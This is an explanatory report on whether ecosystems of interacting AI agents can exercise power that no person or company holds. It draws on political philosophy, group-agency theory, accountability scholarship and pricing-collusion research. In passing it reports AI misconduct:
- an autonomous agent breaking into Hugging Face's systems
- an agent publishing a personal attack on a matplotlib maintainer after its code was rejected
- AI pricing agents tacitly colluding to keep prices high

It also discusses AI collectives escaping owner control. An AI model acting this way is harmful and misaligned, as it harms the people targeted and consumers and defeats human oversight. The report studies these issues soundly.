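# Can a distributed AI ecosystem hold power without any identifiable power holder?

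## What would it mean for AI power to have no holder?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. It can search, negotiate, book and pay. As people use more agents, the agents interact more with one another, and some of the results are ones nobody chose. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether such results can amount to power over people, and whether that power can exist without a holder. This matters in practice because institutions that restrain power start by looking for someone who has it. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), every accountability framework from Roman tort law to the EU AI Act assumes that, for any consequential outcome, at least one identifiable party was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear responsibility.

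Suppose that thousands of people each authorise an agent to buy household goods, with a spending limit and a few preferences, and that shops authorise agents to sell. Over some months the agents settle into standard terms, including refunds as store credit instead of money. Nobody who authorised an agent asked for this, and most never thought about refunds. A buyer who tells her agent to insist on cash finds that the sellers' agents move on to the next customer. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes the general pattern, in which nobody authorised the terms that came to prevail even though somebody authorised each bargain.

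AI power without a holder is so far mostly a thought experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI unveiled a "Wallet" that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets, but Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle their transactions. AI agents placed about $20 million of orders through the payment company Stripe from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier.

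### The terms

An AI ecosystem consists of many AI models, platforms, companies and users whose actions affect one another, and it has no single owner. The shoppers and the shops form one with their agents, the companies whose models run the agents, and the platforms where the agents interact.

Power means a lasting capacity to shape what others can do, get or believe. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) similarly describes three ways to have power over people: affecting how well their lives go, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. The store-credit rule qualifies if it lasts, because it changes what every buyer can get. Lazar limits power to agents for his own purposes, and does not settle the old dispute over whether social structures, the networks of roles, norms and incentives that people live within, can have it too. This report defines power by the capacity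 alone, because limiting it to agents would rule out power without a holder by definition, whatever AI systems turned out to be like.

A power holder is a person, organisation or other agent that can direct the power and could have used it differently. By Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A shopping agent that merely follows its owner's rules fails the last condition, so its owner holds the power. An AI system whose conduct comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale its owners cannot effectively control, may pass. Lazar thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. Power therefore has no holder only if no human, company or AI system holds it.

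The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. Baronchelli finds the idea in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which calls the one who acts the "actor" and the one who owns the action the "author". When an actor has authority to make an agreement, the agreement binds the author as if the author had made it in person. For example, if a shopper's agent accepts store credit while acting within its instructions, the shopper has accepted it.

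Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability more narrowly than everyday use does, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be the actor's principal, as when a parliament questions a minister, or a body such as a court, which is nobody's principal. Bovens requires possible consequences because without them the actor is only providing information. On this definition, a public database of the refund terms that agents agree to would provide transparency but not accountability, because nobody would have to defend the terms to anyone.

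Liability is a legal duty to pay or make good, and it may exist without blame.

Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction, modification or shutdown by those entitled to order it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015), which defines an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist. The system must also not deceive its programmers, and any new agents it builds must be corrigible. A more recent paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes goals that allow changes "requested through designated channels". Both descriptions assume one system and somebody with the standing to correct it. In the shopping case, every agent could be perfectly corrigible and the store-credit rule would still stand, because no owner's order applies to it.

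### Hidden, untraced, shared or absent

When people cannot say who is behind an outcome, the power holder may be hidden or untraced, several parties may share the power, or there may be no holder. These cases are easy to confuse from outside, and they call for different responses.

A hidden holder is known to insiders, so the response is disclosure. Suppose an executive has the marketplace where the agents meet rank sellers higher if they refuse cash refunds. The staff know this, but buyers see only that store credit has become normal. One person can have that much reach. In *Lecture I* (2024), on online platforms, Lazar gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically polarising posts. Commercial secrecy helps to hide such choices. Drawing on interviews with 27 AI professionals, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue in *No One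 to Blame* (2026) that market incentives sustain this kind of secrecy. One computer scientist told them that how a firm uses AI is almost a trade secret.

An untraced holder exists, but the people looking have not found them. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Nguyen and colleagues discuss a smaller incident, in which an agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib after the agent's proposed code was rejected. Nobody could identify the agent's operator for over a week.

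Investigation helps here, as do records that make it possible. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the option of requiring any AI agent that enters a contract to be registered to a person or entity legally responsible for everything it does. Registration might have shortened the search for the matplotlib agent's operator, but it wouldn't help in the store credit example, where every shopping agent already has a known owner.

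Shared power has many holders, each with partial control over the result. The model developer decides how its agents bargain by default, the marketplace decides how they exchange offers, and a few big retailers decide what their own agents will accept. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold anyone to account for it. This is known as the problem of many hands, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds it in the EU AI Act. The Act gives duties to providers and deployers of AI systems, but the outside firms that make the tools agents rely on often fall into neither category. Governing agents that interact also takes information about the whole ecosystem that no single actor can obtain. Shared power calls for dividing up duties and getting the parties to act together.

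Power has no holder when, for example, each agent accepts store credit because the others do, and no developer, marketplace or retailer could change that rule by changing its own conduct. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes norms that arise among agents in this way, "without central design or enforcement". Baronchelli reports experiments in which a population of agents came to strongly prefer one name, though no agent showed that preference on its own.

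*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) contrasts markets, which emerge from the behaviour of many actors and cannot be held responsible for particular decisions, with AI systems, which a regulator can address because they have boundaries and identifiable outputs. In an ecosystem of shopping agents, a regulator can address each agent, but the whole behaves like a market. Disclosure would reveal no secret decision, and an investigation would lead to thousands of owners who did nothing unusual. The remaining options are to change the conditions under which the agents deal, or to give authority over those conditions to someone who does not have it now.

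An agent without an owner is a different case, because its power may still have a holder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that nothing technical prevents someone from setting up an AI that trades shares from bank accounts it controls itself. Such an agent might run for a long time with no identifiable human behind it. But someone set it up, and that person may just not have been traced. If they have died or lost control of the agent, the agent itself may pass Lazar's test and be the holder.

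*Operational Agency* (2026) gives a less clear example in platforms where AI agents interact mainly with other AI agents. An agent there may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, so that its conduct is "untraceable to any single human principal's choices". That description fits shared power and absent power equally well, but there would be contributors worth pursuing only if the power were shared.

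Nguyen and colleagues make a related distinction. They argue that most earlier research treats gaps in accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove, but that some arrangements have no available actor who could answer for the outcome, and no effort will produce one until the arrangement itself changes. The distinction is useful, but their main example, the matplotlib agent, had a human operator all along.

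### Who could change it, who gains, who answers, who is to blame

People arguing about who is "behind" an outcome tend to mix up four questions: who could change it, who gains from it, who is accountable for it, and who is to blame. For the store-credit rule, each question can have a different answer.

Sellers gain because some credit goes unspent. A small shopkeeper who has never looked at her agent's settings earns a little more each month from a rule she did not bring about and could not end. The political theorist Brian Barry defined power as a person's ability to change outcomes in the direction that person desires, and he distinguished it from luck. On that view the shopkeeper is lucky, though her luck may be regular and predictable if the market's structure keeps favouring people in her position. *Power and Luck* (2012) disputes where Barry and his successor Keith Dowding draw the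 line, but some such line is necessary because otherwise everyone who profits from an arrangement would count as one of its rulers.

Someone who could change the outcome may gain nothing from it. Suppose a single payment company handles most of the agents' purchases. It could perhaps end the rule in a week by refusing to process any sale that did not offer cash refunds. It earns the same fee either way and may never have heard of the rule. If it can end the rule, the shopping case does have a power holder, even if the company never uses that power.

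Who must answer depends on what the law and other institutions require. A consumer authority might well summon the shopkeeper because her name is on the receipt, and she would have to explain a term she cannot change. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (2026) examines such mismatches between the position that rules give an actor and what the actor can do. It argues that powers and duties become highly problematic where nobody can perform the actions they call for. Nguyen and colleagues call it "nominal responsibility" when people are responsible on paper but lack the authority to intervene.

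The owners set sensible limits and the developers built agents that bargain competently, so there may be no one to blame. Someone may still be liable. One of the professionals in the interviews that Nguyen and colleagues analysed compared an AI system to a dog, saying that if it bites you, you sue the owner. That owner may have taken every reasonable care. In other cases, a firm takes the benefits of an AI system and disclaims the harms. OpenClaw's software licence disclaims liability all along the chain of people who build and run it.

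Whether power has a holder depends on who could change the outcome. A legislature could make every shop liable for losses from the store-credit rule, which would give buyers someone to sue, but liability would not give any shop control over the rule.

### What would count as a yes

An AI ecosystem holds power without a power holder if it has a lasting effect on people's options, no agent can direct that effect, and searching harder would not reveal an agent that can.

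Because the effect must last, brief accidents don't count. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Baronchelli recalls, automated trading helped cause a plunge in US markets, but they largely recovered within about half an hour, and the crash gave nothing lasting power over anyone. The effect on each person can be small. Lazar notes that in an evenly divided electorate, an influence of a fraction of a per cent on each voter could add up to a very significant one overall.

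Whether an agent is "able to direct" power should probably depend on what it could do with the authority, information and technical means it already has. If a possible agreement were enough, everything people do together would have a holder, because every shopper and every shop could agree tomorrow to bring back cash refunds, and the rule would vanish. Lazar separates groups, which have internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from aggregates, which are mere sets of people, like the users of Facebook. He allows that an aggregate can have power over others, but it has no means of deciding to use that power differently, so it is not a power holder as defined above. A legislature is harder to place, because it can decide things and could outlaw the rule. It meets the standard if it knows about the rule and can enforce a ban, but not if it would first have to create a regulator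 and give it data that nobody yet collects.

The hardest part is showing that further searching would find no one. For five days in July 2026, Hugging Face could not identify anyone behind the intruder in its systems. A failed search is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. For the shopping agents, investigators would have to examine the developers' training choices, the marketplace's ranking rules and the payment company's conditions, and then show that changing any one of them would not change the store-credit rule.

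## Can there be power that nobody holds?

Suppose investigators searched the shopping market thoroughly and found nobody who could end the store-credit rule. Some philosophers would deny that the rule involves power. They think power belongs to agents, and that where no agent could have done otherwise, people face circumstances, as they do in bad weather. Others think power can be impersonal, so failing to find a holder doesn't show that there is no power. The investigators may also have overlooked a candidate, because the ecosystem itself might be an agent.

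### Power as something agents have

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known definition of power in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl wanted a definition that researchers could check against observable decisions. He studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded who got their way.

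In *Power* (2005, first published in 1974), the social theorist Steven Lukes argues that Dahl described only one of three dimensions of power. The first is prevailing over open opposition. The second, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had described in 1962, is controlling the agenda so that a grievance never becomes a dispute. In the third, the powerful influence what other people want and believe, against those people's interests, so that the grievance never forms. Little of this third kind of power is visible, so a researcher has to infer it by showing that people would have thought and acted differently without it.

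Each dimension could have a counterpart among the shopping agents. A large retailer turns away a buyer who insists on cash refunds. A marketplace leaves the refund method off its standard offer form, so buyers' agents cannot negotiate it. Retailers advertise store credit as the modern kind of refund until buyers stop wanting anything else. In all three cases, identifiable companies could have acted otherwise.

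Lukes does not require those who hold power to intend harm. Agents can have power that they never use or whose effects they do not intend, and they can exercise power by failing to act. His 1974 book drew on Matthew Crenson's study of Gary, Indiana, where US Steel's reputation helped keep air pollution off the town's agenda for years, even though the company said very little about it.

Lukes keeps agents in the definition of power because part of the point of locating power, he writes in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), a dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, is to fix responsibility for what follows from someone's action or inaction. In his view, an agent has power only when it can choose whether to act. If its circumstances leave it no choice, it is powerless and only passes on the pressure it is under.

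Philip Pettit's theory of domination needs an agent for a different reason. *Machine learning and power relations* (Maas, 2022) summarises domination as subjection to a superior and unaccountable power. A benevolent dictator still dominates his subjects, because he could change his behaviour and they could do nothing about it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit allows the dominating party to be a person, a corporation or some other collective, but not a mere system or network, because the wrong lies in living at the mercy of someone else's will and a system has no will.

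### Impersonal power

Michel Foucault argued in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976) that power relations are "intentional and nonsubjective". Officials, doctors and parents use local tactics with clear aims, but these tactics combine into larger patterns that nobody designed. His most famous example, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), is the Panopticon, a prison planned by Jeremy Bentham in which inmates can never tell whether a guard in the central tower is watching. They begin to police themselves, and almost anyone can staff the tower. But such a prison would still have an architect, and a governor who could open the doors. The example is therefore better evidence that power can require little effort from its holder than that power can exist without a holder.

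In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody." An official applies rules he did not write, and so does his superior. Arendt thought this the most tyrannical government of all, because tyranny traditionally means government that gives no account of itself, and in a bureaucracy there is nobody left to ask for one. She reserved the word "power" for people acting together, so her phrase is about rule. Pettit would say that there can be no domination without a dominator, but Arendt thought people were worse off without a ruler to complain to.

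Iris Marion Young was more concerned with markets and other everyday social processes. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to commute to her job, and then cannot pay the three months' rent that a new landlord wants as a deposit. The people she deals with break no law and treat her decently, but she still faces homelessness. Young calls this structural injustice, which arises when many people pursue ordinary aims within accepted rules and together expose others to domination or deprivation. She still speaks of power as something participants have, and thinks those with more of it have more responsibility for changing the structure.

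In *De-facing power* (1998), Hayward objects that political scientists give power a "face" by treating it as an instrument that the powerful use on the powerless. She would define it as a network of social boundaries that limits what is possible for everyone, including the people at the top.

Some philosophers in Pettit's tradition have since moved part of the way towards her view. Maas cites Dorothea Gädeke among those who hold that domination depends on larger social structures. Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) argues that a mugger does not, because he has only a momentary opportunity, whereas a dominator's power rests on lasting structures. Her account still includes a dominator, but William Clare Roberts describes domination without one in *Marx's Inferno* (2017). He reads Marx as arguing that a market dominates everyone who must sell in it, including owners of firms, because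 each of them depends on the unchecked decisions of all the others.

### Hayward and Lukes on housing

The dialogue between Hayward and Lukes centers on why poor and Black residents of older American cities have trouble finding decent, affordable homes. Some of the causes are easy to attribute to particular people. Landlords discriminate, corrupt officials bend the law, and honest officials make routine decisions that they could make differently. Lukes counts all these people as powerful because they could have made a difference. He calls the problem structural to the extent that it is the uncoordinated result of many people pursuing their own interests.

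Hayward thinks this remainder is too important to leave out. During the twentieth century, factories and middle-class white families left the older cities, which lost tax revenue just as Black migrants from the rural South arrived and needed affordable housing. Few people would blame a family for moving to the suburbs. Yet the result came from human choices, including public investment in the suburbs and laws that let each municipality control its own land and spend its taxes on its own residents. People could change those laws. Her best reason for calling all of this "power" is that people study power to criticise and change arrangements that leave some less free than others. A definition that covers only responsible agents excludes many such arrangements from the start.

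Her most useful evidence is the history of the Federal Housing Administration's mortgage programme. From its start in the New Deal to the early 1960s, the programme insured loans on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of those loans went to African Americans. The agency backed white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive areas. Anyone asking who held power over housing in 1940 could have named the agency and its officials. By 2008 no government agency discriminated in this way, but the constraint on African American buyers remained, because white homeowners had acquired an interest in protecting their property values and the division of cities into self-governing suburbs let them act on it.

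Lukes replies that people can study and contest a structure without calling it a source of power. His best reason for tying power to agents is that the powerful can use talk of structure as an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. *Time* magazine put the words "system failure" on its cover. Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. His decision made it harder for federal officials to say that the rules had left them no choice.

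Hayward accepts that this can happen and points to the opposite excuse. If only responsible agents can be powerful, people who benefit from an unfair pattern can say that nobody intended it, so there is nothing to put right. She borrows Young's idea of political responsibility, a shared duty to understand and change an outcome that one helped to produce without being at fault. Hayward and Lukes end with a scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is behind the bulldozing of his house. The tractor driver tells him that the orders came from the bank, which takes its own orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

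### Back to the shopping agents

The payment company might be able to end the store-credit rule, and it would benefit from having the rule described as structural. If it can end the rule, Lukes would hold it responsible, since he counts people who could remedy a constraint as powerful even if they did nothing to cause it. Someone who started from Hayward's definition might never check whether the company can end the rule, though the definition doesn't prevent them from checking.

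Now suppose that nobody is in such a position. That doesn't help a buyer who needs her money back to pay the rent. In Lukes's terms, she faces a constraint but is under no one's power, so a consumer authority whose job was to restrain the powerful would have to drop her case. Hayward would say that the authority does have a case, because the constraint is significant, unequal and remediable, and that it should examine the conditions that make store credit the safe choice for every seller's agent.

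Lukes questions who could do the remedying, and says that Hayward's argument amounts to an appeal to collective agency. He counts people as powerful if they could "realistically" make a difference, alone or "in alliance with one another", which presumably rules out an agreement among every shopper and every shop. Three large retailers could perhaps restore cash refunds by all changing their terms, so it would be reasonable to say that they share power over the rule. Ten thousand small shops don't share that power if they have no association and no way to stop one another from going back to store credit. They could acquire it by building an organisation, but until they do, nobody is able to remedy the rule, even though it is remediable.

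Hayward's conditions also fix a problem with defining power only as a lasting capacity to shape what others can do. By that definition, a mountain range has power. The store-credit rule differs from a mountain range because people maintain it through their agents' conduct, and that conduct could be different.

Domination is harder to find in this market. No seller can single out a buyer and threaten her with worse terms, and she doesn't have to flatter anyone for better ones. Such threats and flattery are part of what makes life under even a kind dictator degrading. But the buyer is still insecure in a way that should trouble someone who accepts Pettit's argument, because the agents might settle on no refunds at all next year and nobody would have to justify the change to her. Roberts's reading of Marx covers this kind of insecurity, but Pettit's definition does not.

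### Is this a dispute about a word?

Hayward and Lukes agree on nearly all the facts about American housing, including that white flight limited what Black residents could do, that nobody coordinated it, and that people could change its effects. They disagree about whether to call this power. Dowding (2008), in *Agency and structure*, argues that structural and agent-centred accounts can both describe the world without contradicting each other. The choice between them depends on the question, and on what the person choosing wants to change and whom they want to hold responsible.

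The philosopher Peter Morriss, whom Lukes discusses, helps to explain why both usages survive by asking what people need concepts of power for. Sometimes they want to know who can get something done, as when the CIA, in Brian Barry's example, needs to know whom to bribe. Sometimes they want to know whom to hold responsible. And when they judge a whole society, they want to know how far its members can meet their own needs and how free they are from the power of others. The first two purposes require an agent, but people can judge whether buyers can get what they need from a market without identifying one.

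Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, criticises both Lukes and Hayward, arguing that one or other of their frameworks cannot satisfactorily explain some cases. The history of American mortgages suggests why a single framework may not be enough, since officials created a pattern that then continued without them.

The disagreement is therefore largely about the word "power". But whether any agent could have changed the outcome with the means it had does not depend on what that word means. Lukes concedes that answering this question takes judgement and is often contentious, as it was in New Orleans. If no agent could have done so, and the constraint is lasting, social and changeable, then what Hayward calls power exists without a holder, and Lukes has to call it something else.

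### Could the ecosystem itself be the holder?

A company can hold power that none of its employees has, and perhaps an AI ecosystem can too, but it would have to be an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, such as beliefs, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, or goals, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with its beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three.

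List thinks that firms, courts and states are agents too. He argues that social scientists cannot make sense of what these bodies do without treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as maximising profit, and theorists of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. List says that if we need an idea to explain something's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe it, as we do with gravity. Pedestrians on a street do not form an agent, because treating them as one does not explain anything better. Neither do workers on strike, who act together but still decide individually.

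In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit use a puzzle called the discursive dilemma to argue against treating a group's beliefs as a summary of its members' beliefs. Suppose a retailer uses three AI reviewers to settle refund claims. Its policy is to refund a buyer if and only if the item was faulty and the buyer reported it within 30 days.

| | Was it faulty? | Reported in time? | Is cash due? |
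|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each reviewer is consistent. Most reviewers think the item was faulty, most think the buyer reported it in time, and most think that no cash is due. To be consistent, the panel has to go against the majority on at least one of these questions. If it votes on the two premises and derives the conclusion, it will hold that cash is due although two of its three members disagree. If the policy had a third requirement, and each reviewer doubted a different one, the same method would lead the panel to hold that cash was due while all three members denied it.

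List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. A procedure cannot guarantee complete and consistent group verdicts on two premises and their conjunction if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule, based only on members' views on that proposition. The refund panel avoids the problem by dropping the last requirement. It derives its conclusion about whether cash is due instead of voting on it, so that conclusion no longer depends only on what members think about that question.

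Some philosophers, known as eliminativists, regard group agency as at most a useful fiction. *Groups as fictional agents* applies a principle of parsimony, on which an observer should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than is needed to understand its behaviour. Someone who knows the reviewers' votes and the voting rule can predict every decision the panel makes. The dilemma therefore proves that a procedure for reaching verdicts can give a group verdicts that differ from those of its members, but it does not by itself prove that the panel has a mind of its own.

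One company's team of agents can meet List's conditions quite easily. The retailer could add an agent that tracks stock and complaints, several that bargain with buyers, and a coordinating agent with a target of cutting refund costs by 5%. The team's shared records represent the market, the target is a goal, and the team acts on both when it changes its offers. Variengien (2026), in *Human organisations as an intuition pump for AI's unit of agency*, proposes treating groups of AI instances that take coordinated action as organisations. He thinks questions about an AI's values or power make more sense when asked about such a group than about a model's weights or a single running copy.

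But the company still holds the power as long as its managers can reset the target or switch the team off. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, suggests that leaders ask whether they can name the single executive who owns an entire agent-based system, and this retailer's leaders could. The team would hold power itself only if it escaped the company's control.

An open market of agents fails List's conditions, mainly because it lacks goals. It may have something like representations, since prices carry information about supply and demand. But sellers' agents and buyers' agents pursue different goals, and they have no procedure for forming a common view. *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes a family of theories that identify group agents by their accepted procedure for making rational decisions. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, argues that agency should require some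 unity of purpose, and the market has little. List, in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), gives the example of a crowd flowing through a public space, which may have emergent properties without being an agent.

The store-credit rule may look purposeful because buyers' resistance doesn't change it. List discusses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: something is an agent if observers can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as one. Suppose a regulator bans store credit and within weeks the market has settled on high restocking fees. Each seller's interest in its own revenue predicts this with fewer assumptions than the idea that the market wanted to keep buyers' money and found another way to do it. The market would start to look like an agent if sellers' agents gave up revenue to preserve the overall pattern, or divided the work of getting round the ban among themselves.

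### Intelligence assembled from many agents

Some AI researchers expect collections of agents to become far more capable than any of their members, which might seem to make the ecosystem a better candidate for holding power. The idea of building a mind from simpler parts is old. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a mind as many small processes, each doing something that needs no thought. *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) revisits the book.

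The recent versions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow like a city. As part of their evidence, they report that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce internal debates between distinct perspectives, which question and correct one another. Training that rewarded only accurate reasoning led models to debate more, and researchers who amplified the debates found that they helped to explain the models' accuracy on hard problems. But all the perspectives in such a debate are working on one problem set by a user,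 so the experiment gives little reason to expect a common purpose among agents that belong to competing shops.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of agents that is generally intelligent even if no agent in it is. The paper gives the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent sends a second to find news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first assembles the result. A network that could do this across enough kinds of task would qualify. The paper describes this sort of AGI as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than an entity.

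If they are right, an ecosystem could be generally intelligent without wanting anything. List gave Franklin and Rachman an example of ability without agency. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller studied multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland and constructed a hypothetical student who always gave the class's most common answer. This student scored much higher than the average real student, but it was only a way of counting answers and had no goals. Evans and colleagues say that a Sumerian grain-accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe who ran it, but people presumably still decided where the grain went.

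People also disagree about how capable such collectives will become. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly increases speed, and that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. That would limit what an ecosystem could do, but it wouldn't settle whether the ecosystem was an agent, since a firm can have goals without being cleverer than its best employee.

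Some kinds of patchwork AGI would be agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI agents may trade in markets and also form automated firms with goals distinct from those of their members. They also describe a collective that sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow tasks. Such a collective would meet List's conditions, and if nobody could overrule it, the collective itself would be the power holder. They propose monitoring dealings between agents for stable, closely connected groups within the larger network. If such a group formed among the sellers' agents and learned to control refund terms, it would hold the power behind the store-credit rule, which nobody held when the rule began.

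## How can AI systems set terms that nobody chose?

The store-credit rule is a made-up example, but researchers have observed programs arriving at prices and conventions that none of their owners asked for. This can happen when programs adapt to one another's behaviour, settle on a convention, or all run on the same model or very similar ones. Who could change the result, if anyone, depends partly on which of these happened.

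### Two booksellers

In the spring of 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, and the two new ones started at $1,730,045.91, according to Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011). Each of the two sellers had a program that based its price on the other's. According to Eisen's account, quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, the seller profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

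Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27%, doubling them roughly every three days. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and would have to buy a copy if anyone ordered it. Any two such rules raise prices without limit if their multipliers have a product above 1, and neither seller could calculate that product from its own settings alone.

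The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program lowered its own to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. Nobody had chosen the $23 million price, but like the Flash Crash, it was a passing accident and not a case of power. Either seller could have ended the spiral at any time, and readers could still buy a used copy.

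### Prices that stay high

Programs that learn can produce something more durable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of programs sell competing products in a simulated market, with 1,000 sessions for each version of the experiment. The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, meaning every combination of prices that the two firms could have charged in the last period, and a column for every price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period the program updates the cell it has just used:

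new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate, set at 0.15, and δ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. At first the program often picks prices at random, to fill in the table. Over time it experiments less and picks the price with the highest estimate.

Each unit costs 1 to make. If each firm chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they typically settled on prices well above the competitive price and somewhat below the monopoly price. The effect was smaller but still substantial with three or four firms.

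Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and over the next few periods both prices returned to their earlier levels. The researchers interpreted the rival's cut as punishment. If they are right, a firm that wants to charge less would find it unprofitable, because its rival's program would lower its price in response.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) disagree in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same high prices and the same reaction to a price cut. But when they forced one program to raise its price, its rival reacted in much the same way, which is hard to explain as punishment because raising a price isn't cheating. In 914 of the pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of prices, so the return after a cut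 doesn't show that the programs were responding to cheating. The one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but a firm playing the best possible strategy against its rival's fixed program would have earned 17.5% more on average, with a strategy that the programs had never found.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired programs with partners they had not trained with, and the average price fell from 0.669 to 0.134, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had earlier run a similar test but let the programs keep learning. The extra profit fell from 85% of what a monopoly would gain to about 20%, then partly recovered.

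Either firm has the authority and the technical means to replace its program with one trained elsewhere, which would probably bring prices down, at least for a while. It may not know that its current program helps keep prices high. This looks more like two firms sharing power without noticing it than like power with no holder.

Q-learning is also very slow. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the learning time in Calvano and colleagues' experiment at about a million periods, or more than a century if prices change once an hour. The paper finds that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software.

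Language models don't need this training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms in a similar market an agent built on GPT-4. They told each agent in plain language to maximise long-run profit, and gave it the results of the last 100 periods and its own notes from the previous period. The instructions did not suggest cooperating with the competitor or avoiding price wars.

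Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for AI pricing agents, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each set. One told the agents not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other reminded them that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Agents with the first instructions also said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the reminder gave the agents no new information.

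The agents' notes help explain the high prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues went back to early periods, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. High prices also appeared with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

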